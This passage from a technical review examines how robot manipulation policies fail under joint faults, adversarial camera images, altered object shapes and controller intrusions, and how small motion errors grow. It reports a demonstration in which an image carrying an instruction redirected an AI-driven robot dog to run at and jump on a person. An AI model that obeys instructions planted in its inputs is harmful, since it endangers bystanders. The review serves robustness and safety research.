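These findings show that an intruder can take control of the robot's computer. This is deeper access than an adversarial patch gives, because an intruder with root access could in principle change any command sent to the motors. But the disclosures describe which programs an intruder could run and include no measured trajectory like the one from Quarta and colleagues. An intruder would also have to understand the software that moves a joint to make it stop two degrees short.

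Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that in an August demonstration a team called BT6 markedly changed the behaviour of a Unitree Go2 by putting a coded image in front of it. The robot ran on Google's Gemini Robotics models, and the team did not tamper with its software. The image contained an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump, which gave the robot a new task rather than causing a small error in an old one. The team also found a firmware command that turns off obstacle avoidance, which an intruder with control of the software could presumably use.

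### Locked, limited and stiff joints

Much better measurements exist for joints that fail by accident. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on the four LIBERO suites. The simulated Franka Panda arm has seven joints, numbered from 0 at the base to 6 next to the gripper. In each run, the researchers locked one joint throughout, limited it to 5% or 3% of its normal range, or multiplied its friction by 150, 200 or 300. They ran each combination of joint and fault 2,000 times.

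The table gives success rates in percent, with the most severe range limit and the highest friction.

| Faulty joint | OpenVLA-OFT, locked | π0.5, locked | π0.5, 3% of range | π0.5, friction × 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| 0 | 48.8 | 57.4 | 75.5 | 60.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 27.4 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 79.0 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 84.3 |
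| 5 | 78.2 | 86.9 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| 6 | 58.2 | 66.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mean of the seven | 42.3 | 48.4 | 56.6 | 55.1 |

A locked joint therefore halved π0.5's success on average, but the mean conceals a range from 0% to almost 87%. Geometry explains much of the difference. For a small movement, the gripper's displacement is

Δx = Σᵢ Jᵢ Δqᵢ

where Δqᵢ is the rotation of joint i and Jᵢ is the distance and direction the gripper moves per unit of that rotation, in the arm's present pose. Locking a joint removes its term from the sum. The loss is large if the joint normally turns a long way and if each turn moves the gripper far. Jo and colleagues multiplied these two quantities, measured in successful runs, to estimate how sensitive the gripper is to each joint. Joint 1 provides most of the vertical motion, so many tasks become nearly impossible without it. Joints 4 and 6 are close to the gripper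 and mainly affect how it grasps and holds objects.

Adding friction was meant to show that policies fail even when the arm can still reach every position, but the evidence is mixed. For each of joints 3 to 6, π0.5's success rate under the highest friction was within about two percentage points of its rate with that joint locked. For joints 4 to 6, doubling friction from 150 to 300 times the normal value made almost no difference, which suggests that friction was already holding those joints nearly still.

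The results for joint 1 are better evidence, since success fell from 64.3% to 34.0% as friction rose, and was zero when the joint was locked. A later study, *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026), also supports the claim with milder friction. It added 1 to 5 newton metres of friction to joint 2 and ran OpenVLA-OFT on 28 LIBERO tasks. Average success was 40.6%, compared with 91.4% for a healthy arm.

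Jo and colleagues also tested what happens when a fault goes away. They ran the policy with a joint locked for a set number of steps, then released the joint and let the policy continue. The longer the joint was locked, the less often the policy finished the task. They conclude that the fault carries the arm into states unlike those in the training data. It is unclear from the success rate alone whether a better policy could have recovered from those states, or whether the arm had also pushed an object out of reach.

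### Geometric and learned corrections

Six numbers specify a gripper's position and orientation, and this arm has seven joints. If one joint locks, the other six can often still produce the movement the policy commanded. The standard way to find their angles is constrained inverse kinematics, which treats the locked joint as fixed and brings the gripper as close as possible to its target pose.

Jo and colleagues gave this method perfect information about which joint was locked, but mean success still fell slightly, from 48.4% to 46.8% for π0.5 and from 42.3% to 39.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. They explain that the method corrects one step at a time and has no information about the task. To reach each target, it bends the remaining joints into unfamiliar positions, and small errors remain after every step. The policy then receives images and joint readings that look less and less like its training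 data, which can lead it to choose the wrong actions.

This result does not rule out other geometric methods. Khoshnazar and colleagues tested one that estimates from recent movements how well each joint responds and shifts work towards the responsive ones. On their 28 tasks, it raised OpenVLA-OFT's success from 24.8% to 32.9% with joint 2 locked, and from 41.6% to 61.3% on average with one of four other joints locked. But it lowered success on a healthy arm from 91.4% to 81.6%, so a robot that used it all the time would fail more often when its joints were working normally.

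Jo and colleagues instead propose a small network that learns to correct the policy's commands without changing the policy itself. It infers from the last six steps which joint is faulty, then adjusts the three numbers that set the gripper's movement through space. To train it, they paired each locked-joint run with a healthy run from the same starting point. Whenever the gripper was more than 2 cm from the healthy path, the training target was a movement back towards that path.

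The correction raised mean success with a locked joint from 42.3% to 46.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 48.4% to 55.2% for π0.5. It also raised success by 4 to 5.3 percentage points under friction, which was not part of its training, and barely changed success on a healthy arm. The largest gain was for π0.5 with joint 2 locked, from 37.5% to 56.1%. With joint 1 locked, success stayed at zero. The researchers had left joints 1 and 3 out of training because tasks with those faults seemed close to impossible.

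At least some of those tasks were probably still possible for the damaged arm. The correction by Khoshnazar and colleagues learns by trial and error, with task success as its reward, and adjusts the gripper's rotation as well as its position. They trained six versions, each without faults in one joint, and tested each with faults in that joint. Across eight tasks, the arm succeeded in 56.2% of runs with joint 1 locked and 63.6% with joint 3 locked. If the two teams locked the joints at similar angles, many of the other team's failures with joint 1 locked were grade 1, meaning the policy could not finish the task but the damaged arm could have.

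Tests on real arms have been small. Jo and colleagues used π0.5 on a WidowX arm to pick up and place a bowl with joint 4 or 5 locked. Every trial failed without the correction, and most succeeded with it. They did not lock the other joints, partly because repeated tests might have damaged the arm. In simulation, by contrast with the complete failure on the real arm, success rates for joints 4 and 5 were above 85%, though joints with the same numbers may do different jobs on different arms.

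### Noisy commands and a changed body

Training a policy to tolerate errors in its own commands did not make it more successful with a faulty joint in tests by Jo and colleagues. They used RobustVLA, a training method that exposes a policy to disturbed images, instructions and actions. The π0.5 model trained this way succeeded in 47.5% of runs with a locked joint, compared with 48.4% for the ordinary model. Under the highest friction, it succeeded in 52.9% of runs, compared with 55.1%.

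Noise and a locked joint affect the arm differently. Random noise pushes one command too far left and the next too far right, so part of the error cancels out, and the arm can still carry out the policy's corrections. A locked joint removes the same part of the movement at every step, including when the policy tries to correct the resulting error. Jo and colleagues found that the states the arm reached under noise hardly resembled those it reached with locked joints. Training a policy with noise therefore gives it little practice with locked joints.

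### What accidental faults reveal about tampering

A policy has to deal with the resulting movement whatever caused it, so a jammed joint is a reasonable stand-in for some kinds of tampering. Khoshnazar and colleagues locked a joint on a real Franka arm in software, by holding its target angle constant while the other joints moved normally. The arm succeeded in 24 of 30 trials with their correction and in 13 of 30 with a simpler learned correction.

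The comparison is limited in two ways. Accidental faults occur in whichever joint is worn, so the mean over seven joints is a fair summary if all are equally likely to fail. But an intruder could choose the joint, so the relevant case for tampering is the worst joint, where success was zero. The faults in these experiments were also severe, so they do not show what a 2 mm deviation like the one on the ABB arm would do to a learned policy.

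They also don't show how likely tampering is, because that depends on whether anyone can get into the robot and wants to. The available counts are relevant only to access. In 2017, Quarta and colleagues found 28 industrial robots with file servers visible on the internet. Modern Robotics describes a database that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group of security researchers, opened in December 2026. Of its 255 records of flaws in robots, 167 describe attacks over a network that need no login and no action by the user, and only 127 of the 255 have a confirmed fix. The group judged that 81 could have serious effects on physical safety. These counts can't be turned into a probability that someone will tamper with a given arm, because they cover only known flaws and a flaw may affect one robot or thousands.

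## How small motion errors grow

A wrong pixel, a misspelled word or a jammed joint may at first put the gripper only a millimetre off its path. The robot can absorb that error, carry it along or enlarge it, and one formula covers all three cases. Let eₜ be the gripper's distance from its intended path after t steps, along one direction. Then

eₜ₊₁ = a eₜ + d

where d is the new error that a disturbance adds at each step, and a is the factor by which the old error changes in one step. Old errors fade if a is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

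### One millimetre per step

Suppose a disturbance pushes the gripper 1 mm to the left at every step for 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds at 20 commands per second. With relative commands and no new camera image, earlier errors remain, so a is 1 and the total reaches 50 mm. If the errors are random and independent instead, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is √50 × 1 mm, or about 7 mm. Errors in a steady direction therefore do far more harm than random ones, and direction also matters when the robot tries to recover.

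Suppose the robot measures its position at every step and removes a fifth of the error, so a is 0.8. The error stops growing when the amount removed, 0.2e, equals the 1 mm added, at e = 5 mm. If the push then ends, the error falls to about half a millimetre within ten steps.

If the system enlarges the error by 10% per step, a is 1.1 and the total after 50 steps is

e₅₀ = (1.1⁵⁰ − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 1,164 mm

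The error passes one metre at step 49, and more than nine-tenths of it appears in the second half of the run.

| Case, with 1 mm of new error per step | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback removes a fifth (a = 0.8) | 4.5 mm | 5.0 mm | 5.0 mm |
| Random errors, no feedback (a = 1) | 3.2 mm | 5.0 mm | 7.1 mm |
| Same direction, no feedback (a = 1) | 10 mm | 25 mm | 50 mm |
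| Errors grow by 10% (a = 1.1) | 16 mm | 98 mm | 1,164 mm |

### Which assumptions real arms meet

Real arms do not follow the last row for long, because they reach the end of their range or hit something. The low-level controller behaves more like the first row, since it keeps removing part of the gap between the arm and its target. But only the policy can correct a wrong target, and it needs a new observation to do so.

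*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured how errors grow in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. At many thousands of states, Goyal changed one action by about the policy's typical error, replayed the remaining actions in the simulator without a new image, and fitted an exponential curve to the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs.

Over 24 steps, the median growth rate was between 0.6% and 2.6% per step, depending on the task and on where the states came from. Among the four tasks in one benchmark, the rate in human demonstrations was highest for hanging up a tool, which requires a precise insertion. Goyal measured growth over the eight steps of the policies' own chunks on six tasks and found a much higher median, roughly 5% to 12% per step. The gap between the two runs usually grew quickly and then levelled off, because the geometry of the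 task limited how far apart they could get.

Growth of 10% per step is therefore realistic for a fraction of a second, but not for 50 steps. Over slightly longer periods, adding up the individual errors gives a fair first estimate. At 2% growth, a steady push of 1 mm per step would produce an error of about 30 mm after 24 steps, compared with 24 mm from addition alone. This is an extrapolation, because each of Goyal's tests used a single error rather than a continuing push.

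Few errors clearly shrank. Without new images, the fitted error at least halved over 24 steps in no more than 5.5% of states on any task, and at least doubled in 3% to 31%. In the other states, the change was too small or too uncertain to count as either. When the policy replanned from a new observation at every step, clear growth often stopped, but errors clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 states per task. Assuming that a policy removes a fifth of its error at each step is therefore optimistic. Goyal suggests that most of these policies had learned from good demonstrations that included little recovery from errors.

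### Why imitation makes errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learned policy's actions affect what it observes next. A robot's mistake can therefore take it into situations its demonstrations don't cover, whereas mislabeling one photograph doesn't change which photograph an image classifier gets next.

Suppose the policy has a probability ε of choosing a wrong action at each step while it is still on the demonstrator's path. In the worst case, one mistake leaves it lost, so every later step is also bad. A first mistake at step t spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps of a task with T steps. The expected number of bad steps is then at most

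Σₜ ε (T − t + 1) = ε T(T + 1) / 2

which grows with the square of the task's length. With a mistake rate of one in a thousand, the limit is about 1.3 bad steps for a 50-step task and 5.1 for a 100-step task. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected numbers would be 0.05 and 0.1.

According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Ross and Bagnell showed that a problem with only three states can reach this limit. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid quadratic error growth in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator during training. The paper informally attributes this to the learner being unable to recover after a mistake. Many robot tasks do allow recovery, since a gripper that misses a bowl can often try again.

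The argument also counts each action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between words or chess moves, but robot movements are continuous. If the demonstrator moves 2.314 mm and the policy moves 2.315 mm, the policy counts as wrong, although the difference is harmless. A very accurate policy could therefore be counted wrong at every step, and the quadratic limit would not be useful for judging it.

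Rounding movements to a fixed list of values, as OpenVLA does, makes exact matches possible again. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) warn in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

### Exponential growth in a stable system

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns stable systems, which seem safe because the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially. The systems must be stable both on their own and under the demonstrator's control. The theorem covers simple policies, which react smoothly to the current state, have no memory, and contain either no randomness or the same randomness in every state.

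For any method that learns such a policy from demonstrations alone, they prove that there is a stable system in which the error during execution is at least proportional to

1.05ᴴ ε

until it reaches a ceiling. Here H is the number of steps and ε is the error that a good learner can achieve on the demonstrator's own path. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 11 for 50 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two machines that look identical in the demonstrations. Each can move forwards and sideways, but the relevant demonstrations contain only forward and backward motion, to which both machines respond in the same way. They respond differently to a sideways error. With one choice of the proof's parameters, a policy that copies the forward motion exactly will multiply any sideways error at each step by

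1.5 + k on the first machine, and −0.875 + k on the second

where k is the policy's reaction to a sideways error. A negative factor means that the error changes sides. The first machine's demonstrator uses k = −1.5, which cancels the error at once, and the second machine's demonstrator uses k = 0.875, which does the same. On the wrong machine, either reaction makes the error 2.375 times larger at every step.

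The training data contains no sideways errors, so the learner cannot determine from it which reaction is right. The best compromise is k = −0.3125, which multiplies the error at each step by 1.1875 on one machine and by −1.1875 on the other. On both machines, the size of the error grows by almost 19% per step and is more than ten times the original after 14 steps. A small mistake elsewhere in the task is enough to start this growth.

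Both machines would settle if the policy did nothing, but then it would not be copying the demonstrator. On the first machine, a link between the two directions limits sideways errors, but copying the demonstrator's forward motion cancels that link.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated system of this kind. As training went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the error during execution rose. Random actions kept the system closer to its path than any learned policy did. A low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a policy will keep a system close to its path.

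### Conditions that avoid the result

The theorem shows that bad cases exist, but not that a particular robot arm is one of them. It also applies only to simple policies, and the paper describes several ways more complex policies can avoid this error growth. A policy with memory can compare its first actions with their effects, identify which system it is controlling, and react correctly from then on. A policy that changes its reaction abruptly at certain distances can also keep the error within a fixed multiple of its starting size.

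Randomness helps if it depends on the state. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, the policy chooses between two opposite reactions at random, with equal odds. Each step has an even chance of cancelling the error completely, so after ten steps an error remains in only one run in 1,024, but in that run it is very large. This trade-off is awkward for a robot near people, because a policy that performs well on average can still, in rare cases, move violently.

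Better data can also help. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the normal path, the learner sees how to correct errors in every direction, and the upper bound on the error grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. This result requires the demonstrator to keep the system stable, but the system does not have to be stable on its own.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, without such data, errors in an unstable system can double at every step, up to a ceiling, whatever policy the learner uses. A pole balanced on a fingertip is unstable in this sense, but an arm whose motors hold a commanded position usually is not.

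Most current VLA models do not meet the definition of a simple policy because they execute action chunks. In the simulated test, a policy that generated actions by removing noise in stages did better than plain imitation, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved its performance further.

### Why action chunks help

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains this improvement through stability. While a chunk runs, the policy cannot react to its own errors, so it cannot make them worse. If the underlying system is stable, the errors fade in the meantime.

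A simplified calculation shows how long the chunk must be. Suppose a fraction ρ of the error remains after each step, and the policy's reaction at the next observation can enlarge what is left by a factor C. The error shrinks from one chunk to the next if

C ρˡ < 1

where l is the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk. With ρ = 0.8 and C = 5, eight actions are enough. If C is ten times larger, the robot needs 18. The required length grows only with the logarithm of C, and the full proof has the same property. With long enough chunks, the error over the whole run stays within a fixed multiple of the error on demonstrations, however long the task is.

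On many arms, the low-level controller provides this stability by pulling the gripper towards each commanded position. In simulated tool hanging, Zhang and colleagues found that success rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer action chunks. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action did not have the same effect. In a simulated running task without a stabilising controller, chunks made performance much worse.

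One recommendation for unstable systems is to add random disturbances to some demonstrations while recording the demonstrator's intended corrections. The policy then learns to return to the path. In theory, the error then grows at most roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. It compares action chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. The older observation contains less of the policy's accumulated error, so it looks more like the training data.

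For a task of H steps, their worst-case limit on the growth of errors is proportional to 2ᴴ for a policy that reacts to every new observation. For chunks of k actions, or a delay of k steps, it is proportional to

(k + 1)^(H/k)

With H = 50, the first factor is about 10¹⁵, and the second is about 160,000 for k = 10. Both are far too large to use as predictions for an actual arm. When absolute commands set the arm's position almost directly, growth is only quadratic, and chunks reduce it by a factor of about k.

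The measured success rates support part of this explanation.

| Simulated tasks | New action from each observation | Action chunks | Delayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| LIBERO Long suite | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Tool hanging | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

On LIBERO, delayed policies did about as well as chunked policies or better, so making fewer decisions cannot be the main reason chunks help. On tool hanging, delaying gave only about half the improvement that chunking did. When Lazzati and colleagues varied the delay at random from step to step, success rose to 71.8%. They conclude that chunks also combine several ways of predicting each action, which makes the policy more robust.

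Part of the gain from action chunking comes from handling pauses in human demonstrations, which is separate from limiting error growth. People often pause when they grasp a drawer handle. The current image alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, but one chunk of actions can cover the whole pause.

In Goyal's measurements, injected errors seldom shrank clearly during a chunk, so stability is probably not the full explanation. The explanation based on older observations could hold even if errors do not shrink.

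### Why action chunks also delay correction

Both explanations concern errors the policy itself makes. When something outside the policy moves the arm or the object, an older observation is a disadvantage because it predates the change.

The 1 mm push shows the cost. Suppose the policy plans to remove a fifth of the error it has seen at each step, but cannot see the new error that builds up during a chunk. For a chunk of eight actions, 0.8⁸ or about 17% of the old error remains at the end, and the push has added 8 mm. The error just before each new image therefore settles where

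e = 0.17e + 8 mm

which gives 9.6 mm. With a new image at every step it would be 5 mm, and with chunks of 25 actions it would be about 25 mm. A gripper with 10 mm of clearance around an object would cope with the first two cases and fail in the third.

Shortening the action chunks lets the robot correct outside disturbances faster, but may let the policy's own errors compound. An altered camera image corrupts every action in the chunk that the policy predicts from it, but shorter chunks give the attacker more chances to mislead the policy. Only experiments can show which effect is larger under attack.

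### Gradual drift in attacked runs

*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) shows errors building up over a whole run when simulated robots are attacked. It tested three world action models, the type of policy that Dai and colleagues attacked in *SteerTrace*. The attacker has black-box access and can alter the digital camera images by about 8 levels out of 255. At every replanning point, the attacker searches for the alteration that most changes the next action chunk.

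On LIBERO, the attack reduced the success rate from 96.5% to 43.1% for the first model, from 98.1% to 61.5% for the second and from 98.4% to 66.1% for the third. Random noise of the same strength reduced the second and third models to 71.0% and 75.2%. That is almost three-quarters of the drop the attack caused in those models, although Li and colleagues describe noise as much weaker than the attack. On RoboTwin, the attack had a smaller effect, reducing the three models' success rates by between 7 and 18 percentage points.

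The attacked robots sometimes failed gradually. In one run shown in the paper, a robot has to put away several objects in order. It starts with plausible movements in the right area, then gradually drifts, knocks over nearby objects and fails to grasp the second object in the sequence. Checking only the first few actions could have missed the problem.

To see whether this was typical, Li and colleagues compared the action chunk the model predicted from each altered image with the one it would have predicted from the clean image. The differences persisted throughout the runs, and their sum was substantially larger in failed runs than in successful ones. This suggests that many failures came from a series of moderate errors rather than one very bad action.

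The totals add the size of each difference regardless of direction, so they do not measure how far the gripper strayed. A push to the left followed by an equal push to the right counts twice, even if the arm ends up where it should be. Failed runs also have more differences to add because they last until the time limit, so totals can be compared fairly only at the same point in each run.

The attacker also renews the disturbance at every replanning point. This adds a new d each time, so the totals would rise even if a were below 1, meaning the robot was correcting part of each error. The experiment is good evidence that repeated small errors can add up to a failed task, but it does not show that a single error would have grown by itself. Li and colleagues did not try the attack on a physical robot because they could not limit the possible collisions and other damage in advance.

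## Why grasping, insertion and placement leave little room for error

A 10 mm error usually does no harm while an arm carries a bowl through the empty space above a table. The same error can make a gripper land on top of a mug or leave a peg beside its hole. Whether it does harm depends on the tolerance, the range of positions from which the next movement still works. *Occluding the Solution Space* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about planned grasps, which fail only if they fall outside the whole region of workable gripper positions, rather than whenever they miss one exact point.

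That region is wide while the arm moves freely, and the policy can still use later images to correct the error. It shrinks to millimetres or less when the gripper touches an object or one object touches another. Free movement can still be unsafe, since an arm may pass close to a person or a shelf, but the harm also begins with contact.

### Grasping

A gripper that opens to 80 mm has 10 mm of clearance on each side when it comes down centred over a block 60 mm wide. If it is 9 mm off centre, both fingers still pass the block. As the gripper closes, the nearer finger pushes the block across the table until the other finger meets it, which centres the block between the fingers and removes the error. If the gripper is 11 mm off centre, one finger comes down on top of the block. The low-level controller keeps driving the gripper towards a target it cannot reach, and the block may tip over, shoot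 sideways or crack.

Once the fingers have closed, friction has to carry the weight. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold an object of mass m if

2μN ≥ mg

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². Lecture slides from the University of Bonn give the same rule as a maximum load of 2μN/g. For a 0.5 kg object and μ = 0.4, each finger must press with at least 6.1 N. At 6.0 N the object slides out, and at 6.2 N it stays. If the surface is wet and μ falls to 0.2, the minimum doubles to 12.3 N. A sudden upward movement also raises it, to 7.4 N for the dry object if the arm accelerates at 2 m/s².

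A finger pressing on a slanted face slides off if the slant exceeds arctan μ, which is about 22 degrees for a friction coefficient μ of 0.4. Squeezing harder does not help, because it increases the force along the surface and the available friction in the same proportion.

A grasp has force closure if the fingers, by pressing hard enough, can resist a push or twist from any direction. Two fingers that each touch the object at a single point cannot achieve this, because the object can still turn about the line between the two contact points (Bonn slides). Soft finger pads help because they touch the object over an area, and friction across that area resists turning.

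This resistance is weak, however. If the robot grips the 0.5 kg object 30 mm to one side of its centre of mass, gravity twists it with a torque of

0.5 × 9.81 × 0.03 ≈ 0.15 N m

If each pad presses evenly on the object over a circle 10 mm in radius, each finger has to press with nearly 28 N to resist that torque, more than four times the force needed to support the weight alone. With a weaker grip, the object swings until its centre of mass hangs below the fingers. The robot still holds it, but at an angle that may make it impossible to set down upright.

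A robot must grip a fragile object firmly enough to keep it from slipping, but not so firmly that it breaks. A grip strong enough to hold a heavy can might crush a paper cup.

### Objects shaped to slip

In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) attack these force limits directly by changing the object's shape, leaving the robot's images and software unaltered. The attacker has to know in advance how the robot will grip the object and then put the altered version in the robot's workspace.

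The attack aims to reduce both lifting ability and grasp stability. Lifting ability is the object's weight divided by the smallest grip force that balances it. Changing the object's shape can move its centre of mass away from the fingers, so gravity twists it harder. Grasp stability depends on the weakest combination of push and twist that would break the grip. Small changes to the surface near the fingers alter the directions in which they can press.

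Wang and colleagues simulated 20 household objects with a friction coefficient of 0.6. They counted a grasp as failed if the object slipped more than 2 cm or turned more than 10 degrees. The table gives averages over the 20 objects.

| Measure, for a 1 kg object | Two fingers, original shape | Two fingers, altered shape | Three fingers, original shape | Three fingers, altered shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
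| Grip force needed to lift it | 19.8 N | 26.1 N | 11.8 N | 19.9 N |
| Outside push the grasp withstands | 32.8 N | 21.6 N | 43.0 N | 27.4 N |

For a 1 kg object, the friction rule alone would require 8.2 N per finger. Twisting probably explains much of the difference between that and the 19.8 N for the original shapes.

The effect varied widely between objects. The push that a two-fingered grasp on a computer mouse could withstand fell from 25 N to 1 N. But six of the 20 objects became easier to lift, including a toy aeroplane, which needed half as much force. The attack therefore weakens grasps on average but does not reliably weaken any particular one. The study also did not compare the attack with random changes of shape, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from careful design.

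For a test on a real arm, the researchers printed a lotion bottle and a soup can in their original and altered shapes and added lead balls to bring each object to 1 kg. Gripping the bottles with 30 N and the cans with 20 N, the arm lifted both originals and dropped both altered versions. The paper does not say how many times they repeated the test.

PointNetGPD, an existing neural network for evaluating grasps, failed to detect many of the weakened grasps. Its input covers only the shape near the fingers, so it cannot detect a shift in the object's centre of mass. A robot that relied on such a network to check its grasps could lift an object with a weak grasp and drop it.

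### Insertion

Putting a peg in a hole usually leaves much less room than picking the peg up. The classic analysis is Daniel Whitney's *Quasi-Static Assembly of Compliantly Supported Rigid Parts* (1982). Whitney (2004), in *Rigid Part Mating*, a set of lecture notes, describes the fit by the clearance ratio

c = (D − d) / D

where D is the diameter of the hole and d the diameter of the peg. For a 20 mm hole and a 19.9 mm peg, c is 0.005. A perfectly upright peg then has only 0.05 mm to spare on each side. According to *Fast Skill Learning for Variable Compliance Robotic Assembly* (2019), the clearance is generally smaller than the uncertainty in a robot's position, so position control alone cannot do the job. A chamfer, which is a sloping rim around the hole, helps by guiding the peg inwards. If it is 1 mm wide, the peg can start about 1 mm off-centre.

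The peg must also be nearly straight. It cannot enter at all if its tilt, in radians, exceeds

θₘ = √(2c)

which is 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, in this example. A peg with a smaller tilt enters, touches one wall and then touches the opposite wall as well. This two-point contact happens at a depth of about cD/θ. With a tilt of 2 degrees, the depth is 2.9 mm, and with half a degree it is 11.5 mm.

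Two things can stop the peg after that. In wedging, the friction forces at the two contacts point towards each other and squeeze the peg between the walls. Pushing harder only increases the squeeze. Whitney shows that wedging is possible if

θ > c / μ

With μ = 0.3, the limit is just under 1 degree, so the peg tilted 2 degrees can wedge and the one tilted half a degree cannot, although both enter the hole easily.

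Jamming occurs when the robot pushes the peg in the wrong direction. In the simplest case, a sideways force F presses the peg against one wall and produces friction of up to μF, so the peg stops if the downward force is less than μF. With μ = 0.3 and a downward push of 10 N, a sideways force of more than 33 N stops the peg. When the peg touches both walls, twisting can also jam it, especially near the top of the hole. The range of forces that avoid jamming widens as the peg goes deeper.

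Jamming is usually a grade 1 failure. Changing the direction of the force easily frees the peg (Lim, 2022, *On disengaging a peg from a hole*). Wedging is harder to undo because the parts stay under compression. Both can damage the parts and the robot, according to Goli (2024), in *Jamming problems and the effects of compliance in dual peg hole disassembly*. A policy that keeps pressing on a stuck peg can turn a recoverable failure into irreversible damage.

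### How softness and touch widen the tolerance

Whitney distinguishes between large and small movements. Careful planning to prevent errors is worthwhile for large movements, but for the last few millimetres of an assembly, it is better to expect errors and design the system so that the parts go together anyway.

One way to do this is compliance, which means letting the peg give way when it meets resistance. A remote centre compliance sits between the robot's wrist and its gripper and acts like a set of springs. A sideways force at the peg's tip shifts the peg without tilting it, and a twist turns it without shifting it. In Whitney's measurements, a peg mounted this way met hardly any resistance once it had crossed the chamfer.

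The springs react at once, which a camera-based policy cannot do. Whitney considered an arm moving at about 25 cm per second that must correct a 1.3 mm error as the peg crosses the chamfer. The correction would require movements as fast as 50 cycles per second, which no arm with a practical reach could make. At 25 cm per second, the arm travels 10 cm during one 0.4-second action chunk.

A robot can also imitate springs in software and find the hole by touch. The method in *Robust Peg-in-Hole Assembly under Uncertainties via Compliant and Interactive Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2025) deliberately makes and breaks contact with the board to locate the hole before inserting the peg. *Accurate Pose Estimation Using Contact Manifold Sampling for Safe Peg-in-Hole Insertion* (2025) also uses contact to estimate the hole's position. The robot then draws the peg back slightly to prevent jamming, aligns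 it and pushes it in with carefully chosen softness. The tests used clearances of 0.1 to 1.0 mm.

Most of the policies tested under attack receive no direct measurement of force, and a sliding peg and a jammed peg can look almost the same to a camera. A policy can learn to get some indication of force from the gap between the commanded and actual joint positions. Compliance in the low-level controller protects the parts even when the policy has not learned to use that gap, but an intruder who can change the controller's settings, as in the 2017 tests on the ABB arm, might be able to remove that protection.

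### Placement

To place an object safely, a robot has to leave the object's centre of mass above the surface that supports it. If a bottle has a base 60 mm wide and its centre of mass is over the middle of the base, the base can stick out past the edge of a shelf by just under 30 mm. A 2 mm error that moves the bottle from 29 mm of overhang to 31 mm is enough to make it fall.

Suppose the demonstrations put the centre of the bottle 20 mm in from the edge. With eight-action chunks, a steady push of 1 mm per step produced an error of 9.6 mm, which would do no harm even if it were towards the edge. With 25-action chunks, the same push produced a 25 mm error, which in that direction would send the bottle over the edge.

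An upright bottle can also tip over where it stands. When the robot lets go of a tilted bottle, it rocks back onto its base if its centre of mass is still on the inner side of the edge it is standing on. Otherwise it falls. The limit is

arctan(half-width / height of the centre of mass) = arctan(30/100) ≈ 17°

A shorter object with the same base and a centre of mass only 30 mm up could tilt by up to 45 degrees before toppling. The tilt limit makes placement depend on the earlier grasp, because a bottle that swung by 20 degrees when the robot gripped it off-centre will topple on release unless the policy straightens it first.

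Releasing an object while it is moving leaves even less room for error. If the bottle is moving sideways at about a third of a metre per second when its base catches on the shelf, it has enough energy to topple even from upright. *AeroManip-VLA* (2026), a study of flying robots with arms, found that releasing objects while moving made placements less stable.

Once a bottle goes over the edge, the policy can no longer control it, and the fall leaves little time for anyone to intervene. What the bottle is made of and where it lands then determine whether the failure is grade 2 or grade 3.

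### Why nearly equal paths end differently

In free space, the gripper's position changes smoothly with the command, so an extra millimetre in the command moves the gripper about a millimetre further. Contact adds forces that begin only when two surfaces meet and depend on which surfaces they are. A finger beside a block pushes it sideways, while a finger 2 mm further over presses down on it. Friction adds another threshold, because a gripped object stays still until the load exceeds what friction can hold, and then slides. Two paths that differ by a fraction of a millimetre can therefore lead to different sequences of contacts and end far apart.

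How much this matters depends on how close the robot normally comes to the threshold. Suppose its position error along one direction is normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 5 mm. The table shows how often the total error stays within the tolerance when a disturbance adds a steady error.

| Operation and tolerance | No added error | 5 mm added | 10 mm added |
|---|---|---|---|
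| Bottle placed 20 mm from the point of falling | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Grasp with 10 mm of clearance on each side | 95% | 84% | 50% |
| Hole with a 1 mm chamfer | 16% | 10% | 2% |

The same 10 mm error lowers the chance of success by about two percentage points for the placement and 45 for the grasp. The insertion was likely to fail anyway. Moments near contact are therefore natural candidates for critical intervals, the short stretches that largely decide whether a task succeeds.

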